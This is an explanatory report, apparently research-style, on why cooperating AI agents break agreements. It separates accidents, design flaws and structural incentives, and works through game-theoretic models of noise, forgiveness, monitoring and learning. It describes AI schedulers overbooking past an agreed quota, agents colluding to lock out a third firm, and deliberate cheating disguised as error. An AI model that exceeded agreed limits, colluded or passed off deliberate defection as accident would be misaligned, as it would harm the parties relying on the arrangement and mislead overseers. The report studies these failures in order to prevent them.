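# Why cooperating AI agents defect: accidents, design flaws and structural pressures

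## What defection means and how its causes are told apart

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly planning, acting through its tools and observing the result. Agents often work alongside other agents, and much then depends on cooperation. They share a budget or a database, pass each other information, and keep to limits their owners have agreed on. Sometimes an agent breaks the arrangement. Game theorists call this defection, and they studied it among people, firms and states long before AI agents existed.

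The question now matters in practice because organisations let their agents deal with agents they do not control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the term "federated governance" for when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. No organisation can then control the whole environment alone, and misaligned incentives cause new failures.

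Suppose two delivery firms share a computing cluster. Each runs a scheduling agent that books processing time, and the firms have agreed that neither agent will take more than 50 of the 100 hours available each day. One day the first firm's agent books 70. The second firm's route plans come out too late to use, and it loses more than the first firm gains from the extra 20 hours.

Several different causes could have produced the same 70 hours in the booking log. Perhaps the second agent offered to give up 20 hours on Thursday, and the first agent misread the day. Perhaps there was no misunderstanding, but the first firm's developers had trained their agent on a reward for throughput alone, so it takes any free hour, whoever it belongs to. Or perhaps the agent read everything correctly and had a sensible objective that included the quota, but both firms sell in a market where customers drop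 any supplier that makes them wait. A scheduler that waited its turn would lose its firm customers, and the firm would soon replace it.

All of these count as defection, an act that breaks a cooperative arrangement and leaves the group worse off than if everyone had kept to it. The agent need not have intended the breach or gained from it. This definition is broader than the one used in textbook games, where a defector chooses its move.

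### The prisoner's dilemma

The textbook game is still the best place to see why an agent with nothing wrong with it might defect. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that game theorists commonly use, and the first firm's payoff written first, the two schedulers face this:

| | Second firm keeps to its quota | Second firm overbooks |
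|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps to its quota** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First firm overbooks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second firm keeps to its quota, the first gets 5 by overbooking and 3 by holding back. If the second firm overbooks, the first gets 1 by overbooking and 0 by holding back. The first firm therefore does better by overbooking whatever the second does. The second firm can reason the same way, so both overbook and get 1 each when they could have had 3. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party does better by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

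The order of the payoffs (5 > 3 > 1 > 0) creates the dilemma. Their exact sizes matter only for some purposes, one of which is defining defection. When one player defects alone, the pair earns 5 + 0 = 5, compared with 6 when both cooperate, so even a one-sided defection leaves the group worse off. If the payoff for defecting alone were 7, the pair would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

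Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, are usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash, commenting on a draft of Flood's report, pointed out that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round.

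Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *w*, and that the other player uses grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after. Cooperating throughout earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when *w* is 1/2 or more. At *w* = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for cooperation and 14 for defection. At *w* = 0.4, they are 5 and about 5.7, so the same two players, with the same dispositions, now have a reason to defect.

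Milder threats need a longer future. Tit for tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, forgives a defector who returns to cooperating, so a player could try defecting every second round. That earns 5/(1 − *w*²), and it stops being attractive only once *w* reaches 2/3. (Both thresholds assume that every player carries out and sees every move correctly.)

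The argument fails when the players know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People rarely behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that their play in long games of fixed length differs little from their play in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. The proof assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, certain that the other is equally certain, and so on. A slight doubt at any step can make cooperation sensible again. Only experiments can settle whether AI agents play more as the proof predicts or more as people do.

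### Three causes and a test

The market in the third version of the scheduling story is an example of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called structure in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out a great deal, because technology also changes people's incentives. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The railways may have helped to bring on the war even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

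A somewhat different division is more useful for agents that break an arrangement. Accidental defection happens when an agent that would otherwise cooperate is thrown off by an error in execution, perception or communication. Design-caused defection comes from the agent's training, objective, prompt or tools, and would stop if someone changed these while the situation stayed the same. Structural defection comes from the incentives of the situation, and would continue if another competent agent replaced the first.

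"Accident" has a much narrower meaning here than in the older literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for example, counted harm from a wrongly specified objective function as an accident, which would put the misread message and the throughput reward in the same category. This report separates them because they need different repairs. It also treats misuse as a design cause rather than a separate category. If a firm deliberately builds a scheduler to cheat, the scheduler has no fault from the firm's point of view, but new instructions would still end the cheating, so it is an extreme case of design.

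A newer grouping comes closer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It separates mistakes from misalignment by whether the system knew that it was acting against its developer's intent. This is hard to establish for the throughput-seeking scheduler, even under the paper's broad sense of "know", which includes biases learned in training. It is easier to ask what would have made the scheduler stop.

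Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that each view of risk comes with its own "what if" question. Someone worried about misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. The structural view starts from situations in which the risk "would basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". They compare these situations to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set off the slide.

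An investigator can test for these causes in order. The first step is to correct the error and change nothing else. If the scheduler books 50 hours once it reads "Thursday" correctly, the defection was accidental. If it still overbooks, the next step is to change the agent, for example by retraining it on a reward that counts the quota, while keeping the market the same. If that permanently ends the overbooking, the cause was design. The last step is to place a different, competent agent from another developer under the same incentives. If that agent also comes to overbook, the cause is structural.

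The last two steps can seem to conflict. A developer can always hard-code a scheduler never to exceed 50 hours, and that scheduler will not defect, whatever the market does. But it will lose the firm customers, and then either the firm will loosen the rule or a less scrupulous rival will take over the trade. So "competent" has to mean competent at serving the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the test has to run long enough for the market to respond. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes the same persistence, in which a process continues even when individual agents behave differently. His example of a "robust agent-agnostic process" is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several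 times without changing where they eat. Critch adds that explanations based on agents and on the process are compatible, and that each suggests its own interventions.

The test is also much easier to state than to run. An experimenter can replay a simulation with one thing changed, but someone investigating a real incident can observe only what happened and has to argue about what would have happened otherwise.

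### Negligence and mixed causes

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected to both terms as descriptions of existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He argued that "accident" absolves the people who build and deploy a technology, because it suggests an unforeseeable mishap, whereas he expects an obvious risk that developers did not take seriously enough. He thought "misuse" was no better, since hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. His main complaint was that the two categories together leave out this ordinary case.

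Several readers replied that accidents attract plenty of blame. Rohin Shah pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents but still blame on Boeing. Shah thought "structural" sounded more forgiving, since it can imply that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned a lot of blame. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives keep pushing them to be less so.

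The readers seem right about the word. Krueger's worry still holds, because a label does influence the choice of remedy. Keeping cause and fault separate addresses that worry. Calling the misread message accidental defection means that the overbooking would have stopped without the misreading, but leaves open who should have prevented it. If the first firm knew that its agent garbled one date in fifty and released it anyway, the firm was reckless. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, lists the law's levels of fault in descending order: intent, a known side effect, recklessness about a known chance, negligence about a chance one should have known, and accident. Almost any of these levels can apply to a defection, whatever its cause.

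A single accident can have several kinds of cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

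The crash was not a defection, because no two agents were cooperating in that car, but the test still works on it. Correcting a perception error would not have helped, since the car had perceived what it needed to. Switching the brake back on would have helped, so the immediate cause was a design flaw. Putting other engineers under the same pressure might or might not have helped. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers could have made a difference, but insist that the pressure raised the risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the crash as partly an accident, through incompetence, and partly structural. A commenter objected that the engineers had decided to put looking good ahead of safety. The reply conceded most of this, saying that when things go wrong the reason is often some mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives. Many defections by AI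 agents will also have mixed causes. For example, in a market that punishes waiting, developers also train schedulers on throughput alone, so repairing a scheduler helps only until the next release.

### Miscoordination and collusion

Agents can fail to cooperate without defecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. In the paper's demonstration, one GPT-3.5 model had learned the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another had learned the Indian convention, as the paper describes it, of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Neither model defected, because they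 had no arrangement to break. Those models are old now, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating.

Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Most defections in a social dilemma lead to such outcomes. But conflict is broader than defection, since two agents can bargain honestly, keep their word and still both lose because they fail to agree.

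Collusion is cooperation that harms others or defeats a rule meant to keep the agents independent. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28 per cent in two-station markets after the owners adopted pricing algorithms. If the two schedulers quietly agreed to lock a third firm out of the cluster, they would be colluding, and a scheduler that broke the agreement would help the third firm. So an agent that cooperates more readily is not always safer. Hammond and colleagues also warn that conflict and collusion, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as agents become more capable, because both arise from the agents' goals.

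### Mutual restraint

In a scheme of mutual restraint, each party holds back from a harmful or risky act on condition that the others do too. The parties may be AI agents that keep to a quota, companies that hold off from a dangerous line of development, or states. They keep to the scheme because they expect future rounds, so whether it survives depends on how they respond to a breach. The right response depends on the cause. If the breach was an accident, punishing it may destroy an arrangement that everyone still wanted. If it came from a design flaw, the flaw has to be repaired, and the others need a way to check the repair. If the cause was structural, an apology and a new agent will help very little, because the new agent will face the same temptation. The parties then have to change the payoffs or expect the scheme to fail. The injured party usually sees only the 70 hours, not what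 caused them, and a firm that overbooked on purpose has a strong incentive to blame a misread message.

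## Theory: how one mistaken defection undoes cooperation

Under tit for tat, the second firm responds to the 70 hours by overbooking the next day, then returns to the quota as soon as the first firm does. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit for tat won both, in fields of 14 and then 63 entries. Knight, Campbell and colleagues restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, though the field of entries suited it unusually well. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit for tat but has a routine for breaking out of alternating retaliation, won another 31 per cent.

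That routine was of little use in a tournament where every program carried out its moves correctly, but it becomes useful when there is noise, meaning a chance that a player carries out a move wrongly or the other side misperceives it.

### The echo of a single error

Suppose both schedulers play tit for tat, and on day 2 the first one overbooks by mistake.

| Day | First scheduler | Second scheduler | Points |
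|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps to quota | keeps to quota | 3, 3 |
| 2 | overbooks by mistake | keeps to quota | 5, 0 |
| 3 | keeps to quota | overbooks | 0, 5 |
| 4 | overbooks | keeps to quota | 5, 0 |
| 5 | keeps to quota | overbooks | 0, 5 |

On day 3 the first scheduler copies the second's restraint from the day before, while the second copies the first's overbooking. They then swap roles every day, so each averages 2.5 points a day instead of 3. The same alternation starts if the second scheduler misreads the first's booking as an overbooking and retaliates the next day.

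Only another error can end the alternation, and it may make things worse. On day 4 the first scheduler is due to overbook. If it keeps to its quota by mistake, both schedulers cooperate that day and cooperation resumes. If the second scheduler overbooks by mistake instead, both overbook, and each then copies the other's overbooking until another error occurs.

Let *x* be the probability that a scheduler keeps to its quota on a given day, and *e* the probability that a move goes wrong. The other scheduler copies that move the next day, so it cooperates with probability (1 − *e*)*x* + *e*(1 − *x*). The probability of cooperation stops changing only when *x* is 1/2, whatever the error rate. In the long run, all four combinations of moves are therefore equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. Two players tossing coins would average the same, a result that Wu and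 Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit to a 1985 paper by Molander.

The error rate determines how fast cooperation decays. If *e* is the error rate, the amount by which the probability of cooperation exceeds one half is multiplied by 1 − 2*e* each round. With 1 per cent errors, this excess halves about every 34 rounds, and the probability of cooperation falls to 52 per cent after 151 rounds, the average length of a game in Axelrod's second tournament. With 0.1 per cent errors, halving takes about 350 rounds, which is about six minutes for software agents that interact once a second, but 350 years for governments that interact once a year and can therefore ignore the decay.

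A mistaken defection does more damage when players take turns. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, studied a version of the game in which the players move alternately, as agents do when they answer each other's messages. In this version, a single error between two tit-for-tat players leads directly to continuous mutual defection, which earns each player 1 point a turn.

The first overbooking in the table is clearly an accident. The later ones are harder to classify because each scheduler is following its strategy exactly. They would not have happened without the first mistake, but the designers could also have prevented them by choosing a more forgiving strategy.

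### Forgiving at random

The oldest repair is to forgive some defections. Like tit for tat, generous tit for tat cooperates after the other player cooperates, but after a defection it still cooperates with probability *g*. Because the forgiveness is random, the other player cannot predict which defections will go unpunished.

How large can *g* be before it invites cheating? Write *T* for the payoff from defecting alone (5 here), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating alone (0). If errors are rare and the game has no end in sight, the limit is

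*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

The first term covers a player who defects once and then returns to cooperating. The defection gains that player *T* − *R*, or 2 points. In the next round the other player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the defector then loses *R* − *S*, or 3 points. At *g* = 1/3 the expected loss is 2/3 × 3 = 2, which cancels the gain. The second term covers a player who always defects, scoring 5 whenever the other forgives and 1 otherwise. The average score is 1 + 4*g*, which stays at or below 3 as long as *g* is no more than 1/2. The lower of the two limits applies, so with these payoffs a player can forgive up to one defection in three.

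The limit on forgiveness is lower when the interaction is likely to end sooner, because the threat of retaliation then deters defection less. If another round follows with probability *w*, the limit is 1 − 2/(3*w*), or about 0.26 at *w* = 0.9. It reaches zero at *w* = 2/3, the threshold for ordinary tit for tat. A developer can choose how forgiving to make an agent, but the payoffs and the expected length of the relationship set the limit.

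Generosity within that ceiling has a large benefit. A generous player responds to a defection by cooperating with probability *q* = *g*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *g*)*e*, and responds to cooperation by defecting only with probability *e*. In the long run, switches in the two directions must be equally frequent, so the share of cooperative moves is *q*/(*q* + *e*). With *g* = 1/3 and 1 per cent errors, that share is about 97 per cent, and the average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.97. Even forgiving one defection in ten brings cooperation to about 92 per cent.

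In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), Axelrod describes a game in which chance errors helped a player hide deliberate defection. At a conference in 1988, he had an American and a Soviet security specialist play a prisoner's dilemma in which chance reversed one move in six. The American defected in six of the nine rounds. Her opponent attributed most of this to chance, partly because he expected women to be cooperative. She had anticipated this and defected on purpose. She scored 25 points and he scored 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had played tit for tat and made amends for their own accidental defections, she would have scored 27 and he would have scored 22.

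### Contrition and Pavlov

Contrite tit for tat is a strategy that makes amends for its own mistaken defections. It starts out content and cooperates. If the other player defects against it, it becomes provoked and defects until the other cooperates. If it defects by mistake, it becomes contrite. It then cooperates, accepts the retaliation without hitting back, and becomes content again once a cooperative move has gone through. When both players use this strategy, a mistaken defection leaves each of them only one point worse off. The player who made the mistake gets 5 and then 0, the other gets 0 and then 5, and both are cooperating again by the third round.

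Contrition works only for errors of execution, and only when the player who made the error knows about it. A contrite player cannot repair its partner's mistakes. If the partner plays plain tit for tat and defects by accident, the two take turns retaliating until the next error. Contrition also doesn't help with errors of perception. A player who misreads a cooperative move thinks it is the victim and retaliates. Its partner sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too. The scheduler that misread "Thursday" has the same problem, because it believes it kept to the agreement. Generous tit for tat copes with both kinds of error because it forgives some defections, whatever their cause.

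Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after either of the two higher payoffs and switches after either of the two lower ones, regardless of who was at fault. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players defects by mistake, that player gets 5 and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. A misread move sets off the same sequence one round later. In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, Kraines and Kraines (1993) treat the rule as one of a family that learns by reward and punishment, much as many animals do.

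Cooperation recovers quickly, but only the victim loses points. Over the two bad rounds, the player who slipped earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation, while the victim earns 1. A player who defects deliberately therefore loses nothing either. Against an opponent who always defects, Pavlov cooperates every second round, so the opponent's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1. Wu and Axelrod point out that, with these payoffs, permanent defection against Pavlov earns more than cooperation whenever the future counts for less than the present. Pavlov's recovery also depends on simultaneous moves. Neill found that two Pavlov players who take turns never recover from an error and instead repeat a six-move cycle.

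### Which repairs win tournaments

In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a new tournament with noise. Tit for tat did rather badly, and the effective strategies were generous ones, which cooperated more than their partners did.

In a 1993 simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, Pavlov beat tit for tat, but the simulation allowed only strategies that remember a single round. To test Pavlov against more varied strategies, Wu and Axelrod used the 63 entries from the second tournament and gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed. Pavlov ranked below 55 of the 63 entries. Generous tit for tat, set to forgive one defection in ten, outscored all 63, and contrite tit for tat outscored all but five.

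They then let the population change, so that each strategy's share in the next generation depended on its score in the last. Pavlov fell below one part in a million by generation 100. Generous tit for tat had some early success but faded, and after 2,000 generations contrite tit for tat made up 97 per cent of the population. Generosity helped at first because the original entries had no means of repairing their own mistakes, so other players had to forgive them. As those entries died out, the survivors were increasingly strategies that could repair their own mistakes, and generosity towards them became a needless risk. An organisation whose agents deal only with each other could therefore build them only to repair their own mistakes, while agents that meet strangers would also need some generosity.

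Bendor's *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993) finds a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit under imperfect monitoring. But it also finds that random shocks can help certain strategies that never defect first.

### Punishing bad luck

So far, each player has seen the other's move, though sometimes wrongly. In many arrangements, a player sees only a consequence of that move. The second firm may know only that its route plans came out late, which could be due to the other firm's defection or to a surge of work from other users of the cluster.

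Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what cooperation requires in such a case. Their example is a cartel whose members limit production to keep the price up. This is collusion at customers' expense, but the same logic applies to any agreement to hold back. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but can't observe demand directly. The price falls if another firm overproduces or if demand is weak.

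The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to the output they would choose without an agreement, stay there for a fixed time, and then resume their restraint. Let *c* be a firm's profit per period while everyone holds back, *d* its profit during such a price war, *β* the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, and *F* the chance in any normal period that the price falls below the trigger. If the firms resume restraint *L* periods after the bad price, membership is worth

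*d*/(1 − *β*) + (*c* − *d*)/(1 − *β* + (*β* − *β*^*L*)*F*).

The first term is what the firm would earn from permanent competition, and the second is what the cartel adds. A firm that secretly produces a little more raises its own *c* but also raises *F*, because the extra output lowers the price. The agreement holds if the extra profit from a small increase in output exactly balances the greater risk of a price war.

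When that condition is met, no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that none of the others has. The firms therefore know that a low price means only that demand was weak, but they still carry out the price war. If they let a low price pass because they knew no one had cheated, overproducing would no longer carry any risk, and each firm would start doing it. Generous tit for tat at its limit punishes two accidents in three for the same reason, to keep deliberate defection unprofitable.

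In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering a price war in any normal week, and each war lasts ten weeks. There is therefore about one war a year, and wars take up a fifth of all weeks even though no firm has cheated. Green and Porter chose figures close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. The price wars helped hold the cartel together, although an outsider looking at the price record might conclude that it kept collapsing.

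Better monitoring reduces this waste. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, show that firms can detect every breach from their own sales if swings in demand are small enough, which eliminates undeserved punishment. People may also punish for longer than Green and Porter's theory predicts. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, which tests the theory experimentally, finds that permanent price wars describe its subjects' behaviour better than temporary ones. If parties to a scheme of mutual restraint behaved the same way, bad luck would sooner or later end the scheme for good.

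### What people do

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. To cooperate, a player paid a cost to give the other player a benefit 1.5 to 4 times as large. In most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they could not tell whether the other player's defection was intended.

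Players cooperated more when the incentives supported cooperation. With a benefit of 1.5 times the cost, always defecting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play in which no player can gain by switching strategy. Players at that ratio cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds, and always defecting was both the most common strategy and the one that earned the most. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, where cooperative equilibria exist, players cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds under the same noise.

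The sessions with a ratio of 4 also varied the error rate:

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after starting to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People became much more patient once they knew that errors could happen. When one move in sixteen was an error, this patience kept cooperation as high as it was without errors, but cooperation was lower when the rate was one in eight. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were more patient at the lower error rate, and did not explain why.

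They also estimated the players' strategies. Where cooperation could be profitable, the common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three defections in a row. In each high-error session where cooperation was an equilibrium, less than a tenth of players used plain tit for tat. Nobody appeared to play Pavlov, even at the ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium. It would have earned much less than the patient strategies.

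One of those strategies shows how noise can support cooperation. It cooperates until two consecutive rounds each contain a defection, then defects for ever. Without errors, each player could defect once without being punished. When errors are possible, a deliberate defection is riskier because an accidental one in the next round would end cooperation permanently. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, at a ratio of 4, the rule is an equilibrium only if the error rate is between about 3 and 28 per cent.

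Some players never learned any of this. At the ratio of 4, about 23 per cent always defected, although the researchers estimated that this earned roughly 21 points a game, compared with nearly 30 for the best patient strategy in use. Many of these players hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn what would happen if they did, and noise hid other players' intentions. Players who keep defecting can hold on to a mistaken belief about others because their own defections prevent the evidence against it from appearing.

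### Telling accident from intent

Generosity forgives without finding out what happened. A player with a good record of the other's behaviour can try to do better. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, take their cue from a British officer's story of the First World War. After a salvo landed near a quiet stretch of trench, a German soldier climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the apology fitted how his unit had behaved until then. (Agents that can exchange messages can apologise too, but they can also lie.)

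The Derived Belief Strategy is a program that builds a small model of its opponent. For each of the four possible outcomes of a round, it records what the opponent did next. If the opponent responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, the program adopts that response as a rule. When the opponent breaks a rule, the program keeps the rule for now and starts counting violations. If the opponent returns to the old pattern, the program resets the count to zero and treats the deviation as noise. If the violations pass a threshold, the program treats them as a change in the opponent's strategy and learns new rules.

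The best version of Au and Nau's program had a threshold of four. This was reasonable because errors were frequent in the 2005 competition it was written for, which reversed one move in ten and ran each game for 200 rounds. Au and Nau calculated that a program playing its full 825 games could expect two errors in consecutive rounds in 693 of them. A program that took two defections in a row as proof of bad faith would have ended up in conflict with almost every opponent.

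Of the 165 programs in the competition, Au and Nau's best came third and tit for tat 33rd. The top two programs each belonged to a team of 20 entries by the same participant. The other 19 recognised their teammate by a prearranged series of moves, let it exploit them, and defected against outsiders. Each team's average score was well below that of Au and Nau's program. But Au and Nau's method also had an advantage, because it works best against opponents that respond in a fixed way, as most strategies written for such tournaments do.

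Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a single defection should count. Suppose that errors spoil 1 per cent of moves. The second firm thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the first firm's scheduler is a covert cheat, one that defects in 10 per cent of rounds in all. Then it sees a defection. The probability that it is dealing with a cheat becomes

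(0.05 × 0.10)/(0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34.

So after one defection, an honest mistake is still the more likely explanation. A second defection in the next round multiplies the odds by ten again and raises the probability that the scheduler is a cheat to about 84 per cent. Cooperation lowers that probability, but slowly. An honest scheduler cooperates in 99 per cent of rounds and a cheat in 90 per cent, so each cooperative round divides the odds by only 1.1, and it takes about 24 of them to cancel one defection.

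The firm cannot decide what to do from the probability alone. Waiting for a second defection works well as a test of intent when the opponent doesn't know about it, but if the first firm knows that its partner acts only on two defections in a row, it can cheat every second day. Against tit for two tats, a strategy that retaliates only after two consecutive defections, a player who defects every other round averages 4 points a round, while its opponent averages 1.5. According to Au and Nau, an entry called Tester, which may defect on every other move, beat tit for two tats in Axelrod's second tournament.

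### Assumptions that AI agents may not meet

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but an agent that has misunderstood an instruction once will probably misunderstand it again. Suppose an honest scheduler that has erred once has an even chance of erring in the next round. After two defections in a row, the probability that a scheduler is cheating is then about 10 per cent instead of 84. Errors can also coincide across agents that share a model or a data feed, in which case a second agent's defection is only weak evidence that the first agent was cheating.

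The theoretical models also depend on stable strategies. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, and Au and Nau's program needs several rounds of consistent behaviour before it can rely on a rule. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the old model's record is then of little use for predicting what the new one will do. Even without an update, a language model usually picks its output partly at random, so it may make different moves in the same situation. Experiments are needed to find out how language models play when moves misfire.

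Finally, telling a mistake from cheating requires knowing the error rate. Fudenberg and colleagues told their subjects the rate, but a firm whose agent deals with a stranger's agent has to estimate it, and the conclusion depends heavily on the estimate. If the scheduler's true error rate is 5 per cent rather than 1, two defections in a row should raise the suspicion of cheating to only about 17 per cent. The firm that runs the scheduler knows the rate best, but if it means to cheat, it has a reason to exaggerate the rate, because partners who expect frequent mistakes will excuse more defections. Its partners would do better to rely on tests that they or a third party have run.

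## Training and competition: how agents learn that defecting pays

The schedulers in the last section cooperated until a mistake led them to overbook, but training can produce the same overbooking without a mistake. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets an agent act, scores the results, and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. What an agent learns in a social dilemma therefore depends on whose results the developer includes in the score.

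### Two learners drift to defection

Suppose the two schedulers meet for a single round. The first keeps to its quota with probability *x* and the second with probability *y*. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first scheduler's expected score is

3*xy* + 5(1 − *x*)*y* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 1 + 4*y* − *x* − *xy*.

Increasing *x* changes this score at a rate of −(1 + *y*), which is negative whatever the second scheduler does. Every adjustment that improves the first scheduler's score therefore makes it less likely to keep to its quota, and the same is true of the second scheduler. As long as both still try each move occasionally, they end up overbooking every day and earning 1 point each.

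The incentive to defect is strongest against a cooperative partner, because there is more to take. Defecting also harms the partner more than it benefits the defector. If both schedulers keep to their quotas 90 per cent of the time and the first drops to 80 per cent, it gains 0.19 points a round and the second loses 0.31, but that loss isn't counted in the first scheduler's training.

Its developers could count it by rewarding the first scheduler with its own score plus *k* times the second scheduler's score. The rate would become *k*(4 − *y*) − (1 + *y*), which is positive for every *y* once *k* is above 2/3. A scheduler trained on that reward learns to keep to its quota, even in the same cluster and with the same partner. The drift to defection is therefore design-caused, because it comes from rewarding the wrong quantity, as the developers of the throughput-seeking scheduler did.

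Repeated play can also sustain cooperation, but agents have to learn how. Cooperating is worthwhile only if a player's partner responds to its moves, as in tit for tat. Early in training, a partner's moves may be close to random, and against a partner that doesn't respond, defecting earns 1 + *y* more than cooperating in every round, however long the game lasts. Two learners can therefore settle into defection before either has learned to reciprocate. After that, a single cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to try one.

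### Groups that share a pool

With more than two parties, the standard model is the public goods game. Each of *n* players holds one unit and can keep it or put it into a common pool. An organiser multiplies the pool by *r* and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. A contributor gets back only *r*/*n* from the unit they put in, so they lose by contributing whenever *r* is below *n*. The group gains from each contribution whenever *r* is above 1. The game is a social dilemma when *r* is between 1 and *n*.

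With four firms and an *r* of 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to the firm that gave it. If all four contribute, each ends with 1.6. If one keeps its unit while the others give, it ends with 2.2 and they end with 1.2 each. Agents that learn from their own score will stop giving here too, and several reasoning models in the next section free-ride in this way. In a larger group, each contribution returns less to its giver unless the benefit grows with the group. With ten firms and the same *r*, a contributed unit returns only 0.16.

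### Selection among agents

Defection can also spread when no agent learns anything. Suppose some schedulers always keep to the quota, others always overbook, and customers move towards whichever kind serves them better. If a share *x* of the schedulers are cooperators and each scheduler plays one round with a random partner, the cooperators average 3*x* points and the overbookers 1 + 4*x*, so the overbookers are always ahead, by 1 + *x*.

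Suppose 90 per cent of schedulers start as cooperators, earning an average of 2.7 points against the overbookers' 4.6. If each kind grows in proportion to its average score, the cooperators' share falls to 31 per cent after five rounds of selection and below 1 per cent after eight. Over those eight rounds, the average score of all schedulers falls from 2.89 to about 1.02. Nobody designed or wanted this outcome. It happened because customers preferred the agents that were doing better at each step.

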